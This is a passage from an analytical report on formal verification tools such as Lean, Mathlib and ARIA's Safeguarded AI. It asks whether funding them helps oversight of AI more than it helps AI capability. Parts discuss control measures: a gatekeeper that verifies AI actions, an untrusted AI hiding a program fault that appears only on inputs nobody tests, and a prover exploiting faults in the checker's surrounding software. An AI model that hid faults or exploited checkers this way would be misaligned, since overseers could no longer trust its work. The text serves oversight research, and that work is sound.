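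The main objection to the proposal is that most of what people want from AI is more like advice than like a sorting routine. Mike Dodds, who works on formal verification at the company Galois, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that even ordinary software mostly lacks a specification that anyone could formalise. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. For the threats that concern people most, such as engineered diseases, nobody can model the biology or measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

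The proposal's defenders reply that a guarantee doesn't require defining everything people value. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by ambition, from no specification to a complete account of human preferences, and expect useful guarantees well short of that complete account. A rule that forbids particular harms in a particular setting may be enough. World models can include uncertainty, so that a system has to stay safe under every model that fits the evidence. AI could also help write the models and specifications, which people would then review.

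Listing forbidden outcomes is a good answer for a system with a narrow job and known ways to fail. Railway engineers, for example, can define a collision without defining a good journey. It doesn't help with the research assistant, because the list would leave the quality of the advice unchecked, and bad advice can do harm that nobody thought to list.

The plan to have AI write the specifications also runs into the problem seen in mathematics, where AI can get the formal statement wrong. *Paper2Lean* translated published papers on subjects with precise definitions and still produced a wrong statement in seven of the 20. Reviewers of a specification for a hospital or a power grid would have no such text to compare it with, and they would disagree more often about what it should contain.

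### Which gains needed trained provers

Most of this work used general-purpose models. *Explorable Proofs* used Claude and GPT-5.1, and the audit of the Annals statements used Claude and GPT-5.6. Bursuc and colleagues tested models as released. Z3 and Isabelle, which are conventional programs, produced the labels for the FoVer judges. None of these gains required a specialised prover trained by reinforcement learning on a proof checker's verdicts, although the general-purpose models may have had some such training.

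OpenAI's manuscripts are harder to classify. Leech and colleagues note that the company released the prompts for only ten of the results, and outsiders can't tell whether Lean's verdicts helped train the model that found the proofs or wrote the Lean code.

A public contest to formalise the proofs of the 50 Annals theorems gives some indication of what a dedicated prover adds. By 2 October 2026, the prover from the company Axiom Math had completed 40, a system built on GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 34, and one built on DeepSeek V4 had completed 33. The entrants may have used very different amounts of computing, so Axiom's lead could come from more computing or from the software around its model as easily as from its training.

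## Who built and paid for the verification tools, and why

According to their builders, Lean came from researchers who wanted more reliable software and mathematics, and Mathlib from people who wanted a shared library of formal proofs. On these accounts, AlphaProof is not a clear case of AI safety research spilling over into capability. AI researchers who wanted better provers added benchmarks and training software. A £59 million British programme with a stated AI safety purpose started only in mid-2024, too late to help AlphaProof at that summer's olympiad.

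### Lean and Mathlib

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In 2015, he, Kong and colleagues explained why in *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)*. Programs that searched for proofs automatically were powerful but could have bugs, and users had little to rely on beyond the developers' good intentions. Proof assistants were much more trustworthy but needed far more human work. The team wanted Lean to combine the strengths of both, for mathematics and for checking that software, hardware and network protocols meet their specifications. Their 2015 slides, *The Lean Theorem Prover*, also list education and the synthesis of proofs and programs, but none of these uses concerns AI oversight.

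Two early decisions later suited AI developers. The team released Lean under a licence that lets anyone use and extend it, and gave it an interface that other programs could call. They expected automatic solvers to use the interface to build proofs that people could check independently. A prover trained by reinforcement learning uses Lean in much the same way.

Mathlib began in 2017, when Lean's developers moved most of the mathematics out of the system and into a separate library. According to *What is the point of computers?* (2021), its goals were unclear at first, beyond giving people a place to experiment. Successful projects then attracted more mathematicians, who started more projects. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2019) reports 73 contributors and 140,000 lines of code, up from 15,000 lines two years earlier. Many contributors wanted to formalise modern research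 mathematics, but the library had no final target. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder, but many contributors had a background in academic mathematics, so universities probably paid for much of the work indirectly.

Mathlib's contributors made choices that someone designing a library to train olympiad provers would not have made. They prefer to state theorems in great generality, and they had left gaps in elementary results and olympiad geometry that AlphaProof's developers had to fill or work around.

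Oliver Nash, Bhavik Mehta and Calle Sönne are among Mathlib's 73 early contributors and also co-wrote the AlphaProof paper by Hubert and colleagues. Google DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib for their help, and the AlphaProof team made its own additions to Mathlib.

In July 2023 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that develops Lean. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) listed scalability, usability and proof automation as the problems to work on. It acknowledged support from the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin.

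Sloan granted $1,967,868 to make mathematics "more reliable, searchable, understandable, and accessible". The grant description, Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023), says proofs have become so long that even famous mathematicians are sometimes unsure whether their own are correct. It also says universities are poorly suited to the work Lean still needed.

This money arrived a year before AlphaProof attempted the olympiad problems, so it could have helped. But Lean FRO can't have paid for much of the work of moving Mathlib to Lean 4, the version AlphaProof uses. The Lean community finished that move in the same month that Lean FRO began, according to the organisation's *About* page.

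### Benchmarks and training software

The AI researchers Zheng, Han and Polu built the benchmark miniF2F in the hope that it would "help spur advances in neural theorem proving" (*MiniF2F*, 2021). Han and Polu worked at OpenAI, and Zheng was at École Polytechnique in France. They took the name and the idea from the IMO Grand Challenge. In that 2019 proposal, researchers working on Lean set the goal of building an AI that could win an olympiad gold medal with formal proofs.

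The benchmark took little labour to make. A trained person needed about 15 minutes to formalise a statement, and a reviewer needed about half as long. At that rate, the 488 statements would take roughly 180 hours for each proof assistant.

The first results on the miniF2F benchmark show how much automated provers gained from tools that people had written to help with their own proofs. With one attempt per problem and comparable amounts of computing, OpenAI's GPT-f solved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean but only 1.3% in Metamath. Zheng and colleagues think the main reason was Lean's high-level tactics, which Metamath lacks.

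One problem asks for a proof that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. GPT-f's Lean proof is a single line. It calls `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities, and supplies three facts: a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The last of these is the important one:

$$0 \le (a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab = 2 - 2ab$$

Dividing by 2 gives ab ≤ 1. The model only had to choose the tactic and suggest the facts, and the tactic did the algebra.

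Zheng and colleagues also tested a simple program that used no machine learning and searched through combinations of tactics from a fixed list. It solved 18.0% of the problems, less than seven percentage points below GPT-f's score with one attempt per problem. Much of GPT-f's score was therefore due to the tactics, most of which people had written to save themselves work.

People who wanted to train provers built the software that connected Lean to machine learning. Han and other researchers built an early version and used it to extract training data from Mathlib. LeanDojo, an open-source toolkit for the same purpose, followed in 2023. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind built its own software that could work on many proof states in parallel and return to any of them later.

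Universities and companies both published more test problems. A group at the University of Texas at Austin published PutnamBench in July 2024. In August 2025, Google DeepMind started Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean.

### Donors and companies since AlphaProof

After AlphaProof's olympiad result, some of Lean's donors cited AI as a reason for their support. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading company XTX Markets, gave $5 million each to Lean FRO and Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, describes formal mathematics as a source of datasets and infrastructure for future AI tools. XTX Markets was also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs.

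Gerko's gift to Mathlib supports a new Mathlib Initiative. Renaissance Philanthropy says the initiative gives volunteers editorial and technical support rather than replacing them. The Lean FRO now lists "supporting AI research" as part of its mission, a goal missing from its short founding announcement.

In 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced expMath, a programme to speed up pure mathematics with AI.

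Companies have their own reasons to support Lean. Harmonic, which launched in June 2024, uses it to verify answers from its Aristotle model. In *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, the company describes its goal as "Mathematical Superintelligence" and promises accurate and reliable AI. Axiom launched in October 2025 to build a "quantitative super-intelligence". Math Inc. used its Gauss system to formalise a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions.

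Amazon, where de Moura now works, uses Lean to verify some of its cloud software. In July 2026 it announced the largest single donation in Lean FRO's history, so the amount must have been more than Gerko's $5 million.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, runs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched it. Nora Ammann has since succeeded him as director, and he remains an adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

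In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann describes the programme's original plan from early 2024. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's actions.

ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the programme needed, under strict governance and security requirements. It opened the first call on 2 April 2025 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). The second call had a deadline of 1 October for full proposals, with work to begin in 2026 (ARIA, 2025). This safety funding would have gone directly towards making AI better at formal reasoning.

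ARIA cancelled that part before choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose AI would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed.

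ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and verification. It also stopped hoping for early international agreement on gatekeepers, and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, as evidence that this can work, because its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including when it ran on a helicopter built to carry people.

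By autumn 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software. The whole programme ends in 2027.

The new plan may increase capability spillover. Under the old plan, one organisation with strict security would have developed the machine learning. ARIA now intends to release tools that any company can use, which Dalrymple presented as an advantage. He said in the interview that AI companies want difficult new tasks for training and could use the toolkit to "advance formal reasoning capabilities". Models that learned to use the toolkit would make it more valuable for verification.

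This is still a plan, and neither the interview nor Ammann's May 2026 account names a company that has trained a model with the toolkit.

### Which work came early enough

| Work | Who built or funded it | Date | Stated purpose | Before July 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Microsoft Research, with Carnegie Mellon University | From 2013 | Checking mathematics, software and hardware | Yes |
| Mathlib | Volunteers, many of them mathematicians | From 2017 | A shared library of formal mathematics | Yes |
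| miniF2F | Researchers at OpenAI and École Polytechnique | 2021 | Comparing and improving AI provers | Yes |
| Lean FRO | Simons, Sloan and Merkin at first | July 2023 | Making Lean easier to use and able to handle larger projects | Yes |
| AlphaProof's Lean software | Google DeepMind | By July 2024 | Training AlphaProof | Yes |
| Harmonic | Private company | June 2024 | Mathematical superintelligence; reliable AI | Yes, by a month |
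| PutnamBench | University of Texas at Austin | July 2024 | Testing AI provers | Same month |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Mid-2024; new tools from June 2025 | Mathematical safety guarantees for AI | Only its start |
| AI for Math Fund | XTX Markets, founding donor | By July 2025 | AI for mathematics | No |
| Gifts to Lean FRO and Mathlib | Alex Gerko | July 2025 | Better tools for mathematicians and AI | No |
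| expMath | DARPA | 2025 | Faster progress in pure mathematics | No |
| Formal Conjectures | Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Collecting open problems in Lean | No |
| Axiom | Private company | October 2025 | Quantitative superintelligence | No |

The version of AlphaProof that won silver-medal points was finished by July 2024. ARIA's programme was only starting then, so its spending can't have contributed to that result.

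DeepSeek published its provers between May 2024 and April 2025, so ARIA's work had a little more time to influence them. Only ARIA's theory teams could have been working for much of that period. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, on subjects such as string diagrams, Petri nets and probabilistic programs, and none has Lean in its title. Their main task was to define languages for describing the world and stating safety requirements, which would not have given DeepSeek a faster checker or more training problems.

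The teams building practical tools came later still. ARIA (2025) offered them £14.2 million, with applications due on 9 April and work starting in June. DeepSeek had already released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by then, so ARIA's money almost certainly played no part in DeepSeek-Prover.

There is better evidence that AI development influenced ARIA than the reverse. Ammann's reading list includes the papers on AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and ARIA gave faster AI progress as its reason for changing its plans.

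These dates don't rule out every contribution from people concerned about AI safety. A small grant to one Lean developer before 2024 could have mattered without appearing in any of these accounts. Some contributors may also have worked on Lean because they were worried about AI, without saying so publicly.

Whether safety-motivated work helped to produce the tools that trained AlphaProof also depends on what counts as safety. De Moura and his colleagues wanted to verify that software and hardware behave correctly, so the answer is yes if safety includes ordinary software reliability. There is no known example from before mid-2024 of work on these tools that was motivated by the oversight of AI.

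### Purposes and effects

A tool's stated purpose is some evidence of why people paid for it, but companies and funders also state purposes to attract support. Harmonic promises both superintelligence and reliability. Hubert and colleagues present AlphaProof as both progress in complex reasoning and a foundation for AI whose reasoning people can trust. Based on these stated aims, either project could be classed as both safety and capability work.

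A tool's effects depend more on what it does and who can use it than on why it was built. Mathlib's early contributors didn't set out to train AI, but AlphaProof learned to write Lean from their proofs. AlphaProof's developers added theorems and tactics to improve a prover, and people who check proofs in Lean can now use many of them.

The same reasoning applies to the tools ARIA is funding. Ammann wants a proof checker that runs in parallel and sits close to the AI model, so that many AI agents can test their steps quickly. Google DeepMind needed similar features to train AlphaProof, so a company could use this part of the toolkit for training with few changes. Another part will help people write and audit specifications by pointing out hidden assumptions and counterexamples. This addresses statement fidelity, which matters more for oversight than for training. ARIA makes this work open-source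 or permissively licensed by default, so a company could adopt the fast checker and ignore the auditing tools.

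## The arguments on whether verification work favours oversight or capability

Some technologies create dangers and others protect against them, so the order in which they arrive matters. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) therefore proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) took low-emission technologies as a precedent and extended the idea to synthetic biology and AI. They proposed advancing defences, safety technologies and safer substitutes ahead of technologies that increase risk. This works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and can speed up or delay its arrival. They concluded that both are sometimes possible, and the peer-reviewed version, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps both conditions.

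This policy is hard to apply to proof checkers because the same program protects people who have to rely on an AI's proof and supplies a reward for training the AI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this kind of side effect a capabilities externality. A method that only makes a model better at noticing unfamiliar inputs is a clear gain in safety. A method that does so by making the model more accurate in general has a mixed effect, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capability. For a Lean tool, that would mean reporting how many more wrong claims people catch with it and how much a model improves when a developer trains with it. Nobody seems to have published both numbers for any Lean tool.

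Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for the same problem in safety benchmarks. They gave 26 chat models a general capability score, which was a weighted sum of each model's results on twelve ordinary benchmarks. The weights captured as much of the variation between models as a single number can, about 71%. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

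$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Researchers use two of the benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), in oversight experiments. Scores on these two correlated with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%, while ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren, Basart and colleagues conclude that many methods for overseeing advanced AI are repackaged ways of making models more capable.

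The correlations don't support so strong a conclusion. GPQA was designed for studying how experts can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do, and a model's own score doesn't measure that. A correlation across models also can't show that oversight research made any of them better. The method is more useful as a warning about capability gains presented as safety progress, as would happen if a company called a higher PutnamBench score a safety achievement. Ren, Basart and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good.

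### The dispute over learning from human feedback

People in AI safety have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained to predict people's preferences supplies the reward. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and critics argued that the research had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

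In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) replied that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to accelerate AI, so their accidental contribution should be a small part of total progress. He also thought developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. One commenter objected that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface, the easy access and a better underlying model. He thought training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

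The two came closer to agreement once the commenter explained that the $10 billion was an addition to a total of $200–500 billion. Christiano could accept that figure. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for the effect of the product's release, not of RLHF itself.

Participants also looked for evidence in two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated outputs, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning with a learned reward. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the reward. Outsiders have the same difficulty isolating Lean's effect on today's general-purpose models.

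Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a good answer, but anyone who discounts a capability gain because it was coming anyway has to discount the safety gain for the same reason. The first commenter recalled that defenders of RLHF research had also argued that the work might not have happened without them.

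RLHF could improve a consumer product directly because people can rate almost any output. Lean can grade only formal proofs, which limits both the harm and the benefit of training with it.

### The argument that verification work speeds up capability

This argument has four premises:

1. A cheap, sound check can serve as a reward.
2. Developers use every reward they have.
3. The skill that models learn from the reward carries over to other tasks.
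4. Developers were short of rewards.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalises the first premise. Under his verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on, and Lean meets most of them:

| Wei's condition | How Lean does |
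|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the formal statement is fixed |
| A check takes seconds | Usually; Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds per proof |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes |
| The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution | Yes for validity, less so for whether the proof answers the intended question |
| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | No, but averaging many verdicts gives a success rate |

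Willison (2025) quotes a similar list from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wants a training environment to be "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable", and Lean meets all three criteria.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the law makes. Wei points out that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed the first four conditions, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Easy verification also isn't enough for a system to learn a task. A computer can easily check a proposed factorisation of a 600-digit number by multiplying the factors, but a system that never finds the factors gets a reward of zero on every attempt and learns nothing.

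Theorem proving mostly avoids this problem because hard theorems have easier variants. AlphaProof trained on variants of a problem until it could solve the original. So the premise holds for Lean, provided developers also have suitable statements to prove.

Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Safety researchers are trying to make AI's work easier to verify, so if he is right, each success also gives developers another task to train on.

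Developers don't use every reward they have, because computing time is limited and rewards compete for it. DeepSeek trained R1 with known answers and unit tests, although it was also building provers with Lean. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, lists Lean alongside running a program and clicking on a web address as ways to check a model's output with little effort, and a developer who has the other checks may not need Lean. But a new reward doesn't have to replace an old one, and Meituan did add Lean-checked proofs to the training data of a general-purpose model. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that developers will use a reward when its benefits justify the resources it requires. Better verification tools reduce those resources.

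The weakest part of the argument that verification work accelerates AI in general is the claim that Lean rewards improve other kinds of reasoning, because no published experiment has isolated that effect. People who worry about acceleration can reply that the effect hasn't been ruled out either, since nobody has published such a test on a large model. They can also reply that proving theorems and verifying programs are valuable capabilities in themselves. That is true, but it supports only a much smaller worry about mathematics and some kinds of software.

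Lean had been available for years before AlphaProof, so developers can't have been waiting for a proof checker to supply rewards. Google DeepMind spent more computing time on producing formal statements than on training AlphaProof to prove them.

Developers may run short of rewards later, however. Ren, Basart and colleagues describe an argument against oversight research, that it is "late-stage" capability work, as one of several intuitive arguments they consider unreliable without measurements. On this argument, when models surpass the people who label their outputs, developers will need better feedback to keep improving them, and methods for overseeing superhuman AI would provide it. Lean could supply some of that feedback, but so could learned judges like DeepSeekMath-V2's, though less reliably.

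### The argument that verification work favours oversight

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Trustworthy judgment is in short supply.
2. A sound checker stays reliable as the prover gets stronger.
3. The capability gain is narrow, or would have come anyway.

The shortage was obvious when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that it also affects ordinary shopping. Close research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would probably reveal flaws that the owner hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see, and the same would be true of AI companies. A proof checker helps because customers don't have to know where in a proof to look for flaws.

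The customer still has to know what to ask for. Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system, because what the machine checks depends on the person who decides what matters. A proof checker can't make that decision, and for most advice nobody can write a formal statement. Supporters of proof checking can answer that experts would have more time for these decisions if they didn't have to follow every proof. This is plausible in mathematics and in software with a clear specification, if the experts use that time to read the formal statements.

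The premise about reliability has a good explanation. Suppose an untrusted AI writes a program to sort lists. A person testing the program has to guess which lists might make it fail, and a clever AI can hide a fault that appears only on a list nobody would try. If the AI has to prove that the program sorts every list, it has to account for every list itself. The kernel only checks that each step of the proof follows, which takes more time for a longer proof but doesn't get harder when the prover is cleverer.

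However, a stronger prover may be better at finding faults in the software around the kernel. Lean's developers took only days to fix the fault that GPT-5.6 had found. A learned judge is harder to repair because its mistakes don't come from a single line of code. The premise therefore holds for the kernel but not for the whole process. People still have to read the statements, and they won't get better at this just because provers do. Stronger provers will also bring them statements on less familiar subjects.

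The premise about capability combines two claims, that the gain is narrow and that much of it would have come anyway. The evidence for the first is mostly that nobody has demonstrated wide transfer. The evidence for the second is better, because AI companies and private donors now pay for Lean for their own reasons. But the second claim raises the same dilemma as the RLHF dispute. If companies would have built the tools anyway, overseers would have had them anyway, and safety funders added little.

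This objection can be answered for only some of the tools. AlphaProof trained successfully on many unfaithful translations, so a company that only wants a stronger prover has little reason to help people read formal statements. Safety money spent on that work is therefore less likely to duplicate what companies were going to do than money spent on a faster proof checker.

### A worked example

A small model can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose a programme of verification work brings better oversight forward by O months and more capable AI forward by C months. Let a_O and a_C be the shares of these gains that are additional, meaning that they wouldn't have happened without the programme. Let u be the uptake, the share of the potential oversight gain that overseers achieve by using the tools. The net effect is

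$$\text{net} = u\,a_O\,O - a_C\,C$$

All the numbers below are invented. In the first case, oversight gains 6 months, of which 80% is additional, and overseers make full use of the gain. Capability gains 4 months, of which 25% is additional.

| Case | Oversight | Capability | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 months | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 month | +3.8 months |
| All of the capability gain is additional | 4.8 months | 4.0 months | +0.8 months |
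| Uptake by overseers is also halved | 2.4 months | 4.0 months | −1.6 months |

In the first case, the programme does more good than harm if uptake is above 21% (1.0/4.8). If the whole capability gain is additional, uptake has to be above 83% (4.0/4.8).

In the model, the harm from a month of faster capability equals the good from a month of better oversight, and people may reasonably disagree with that. If the harm is twice as large as the good, the first case falls to +2.8 months and the second to −3.2.

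The inputs also depend on one another. For example, releasing a tool freely should lead more overseers to use it, but it also lets more developers train with it.

The evidence is strongest on the share of past capability gains that verification work added. ARIA's contribution to AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover, for example, was about zero, because its programme started too late. That finding doesn't carry over to future tools, since Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's new toolkit for training. The size of the capability gain is fairly clear for formal theorem proving and unknown for everything else.

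There is less evidence on the oversight side. Studies report how many errors a tool found or how many translations were faithful, but nobody can convert those figures into months without knowing how much expert time the tools save. There is almost no evidence on what overseers would have had anyway. OpenAI's catalogue listed its formal statements as unchecked, which is a discouraging sign for uptake, though this was a single release soon after publication. The evidence therefore barely constrains the two inputs that turned the example negative, uptake and the additional share of future capability gains.

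### Which tools help an overseer more than a trainer

Verification work includes several kinds of tool, and a funder doesn't have to support them all equally. This comparison is a judgment based on how people are likely to use each one:

| Component | Use in training | Use in oversight | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem sets and fast training environments | Supply practice and quick rewards | Measure what models can do; check many agents at once | Trainer |
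| Libraries of theorems and definitions | Supply example proofs and lemmas | Supply definitions that people already trust | About equal |
| Autoformalisers | Turn ordinary problems into practice | Turn claims into statements that a checker can handle | Depends on accuracy |
| Tools that check statement fidelity | Improve practice problems; stop a model from changing the question | Help people confirm what a proof establishes | Overseer |
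| Specification languages | Make new kinds of task checkable | Let people state what a system must do | Depends on use |
| Independent kernels | Guard against false rewards | Guard against a fault in the main kernel | Overseer |

Fast training environments help trainers most because training requires checking so many proofs. Lean had to check 8,192 proofs in each training step of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whereas a mathematician who wants to rely on one theorem can wait an hour for the result. Overseers would need more speed if they had to check every action of many AI agents, as ARIA's gatekeeper was meant to do, but little of what such agents do has a formal specification yet.

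Libraries are harder to classify because they serve both purposes. People training a model benefit from the proofs, as AlphaProof's developers did. The definitions matter more to an overseer, since a statement built from familiar definitions takes much less reading than one whose author invented every definition.

With autoformalisers, early improvements mostly help trainers and later ones mostly help overseers. *Paper2Lean* translated 95.7% of its items faithfully, with about 25 items per paper. If errors were independent, a paper would have a 33% chance of containing no wrong statement:

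$$0.957^{25} \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{25} \approx 0.98$$

Raising the accuracy to 99.9% would increase that chance to 98%, but would give a trainer only about 4% more faithful statements. The actual errors were concentrated in 7 of the 20 papers, but the comparison still holds.

Tools for checking fidelity matter in training mainly when a model writes the statements it is rewarded for proving. A developer who only wants a better prover can supply the statements instead, but an overseer always needs someone to confirm that the statement is the right one.

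Specification languages could favour either oversight or capability. A hospital that writes down what its AI-written scheduling software must never do gains some control over that software. But the specification also makes that kind of programming easy to verify, and under Wei's law, tasks that are easier to verify are easier to train AI to do. One carefully reviewed specification mostly helps the hospital, while thousands of machine-written specifications for invented programs would mostly help someone training AI, even if nobody reviewed them.

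An independent kernel helps an overseer more than a trainer, because most attempts in training fail before a kernel fault could matter, and rechecking every success with a second kernel takes time. Trainers can still use one to prevent false rewards, which would make training more effective and their models' proofs more trustworthy.

### Whether access limits could separate the two uses

If the same tool helps both overseers and trainers, its owner could try to keep only the trainers out, for example by limiting the number of checks per user. Suppose the owner of a new checker offers it only as an online service and limits each user to 1,000 proofs a day. In one day, a reviewer could check all 290 of the OpenAI theorems that had accompanying Lean code. A developer with DeepSeek's settings would need more than eight days for a single training step.

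Restricting access could work for a new tool that is hard to copy, but most of the important tools are neither new nor secret. Anyone can already download Lean and Mathlib, and their owners can't take back the copies. Google DeepMind built its own fast Lean software, so large companies could probably replace a restricted tool. The restrictions would mainly affect universities and small companies.

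Secrecy also makes a checker less useful for oversight. People trust Lean's kernel partly because they can read its code, run it themselves and write their own checkers to compare with it. With a closed checker, they would have to trust the company that runs it instead.

A licence could allow auditing and forbid training while leaving the code open. But companies rarely disclose what they use in training, so the owner would struggle to detect violations. When ARIA chose open tools over its earlier plan, it gave up most of its control over who benefits, in return for wider use.

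Private problem sets are a more promising use of access limits. An evaluator can keep the problems secret, run models on them and publish only the scores, so developers learn how capable their models are without getting new practice material. Evaluators could also keep a private set of formal statements with deliberate mistakes, and measure how many of the mistakes a person or a fidelity tool catches. If developers could train on the set, a good score might only mean that the tool had memorised the mistakes.

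Limiting access to fidelity tools would probably do more harm than good. Journal referees, software buyers and regulators need to confirm what a proof establishes, and many of them couldn't build such a tool. Keeping the tools from AI companies would slow their provers only a little, and would make it harder for those companies to check their own formal statements before publishing them.
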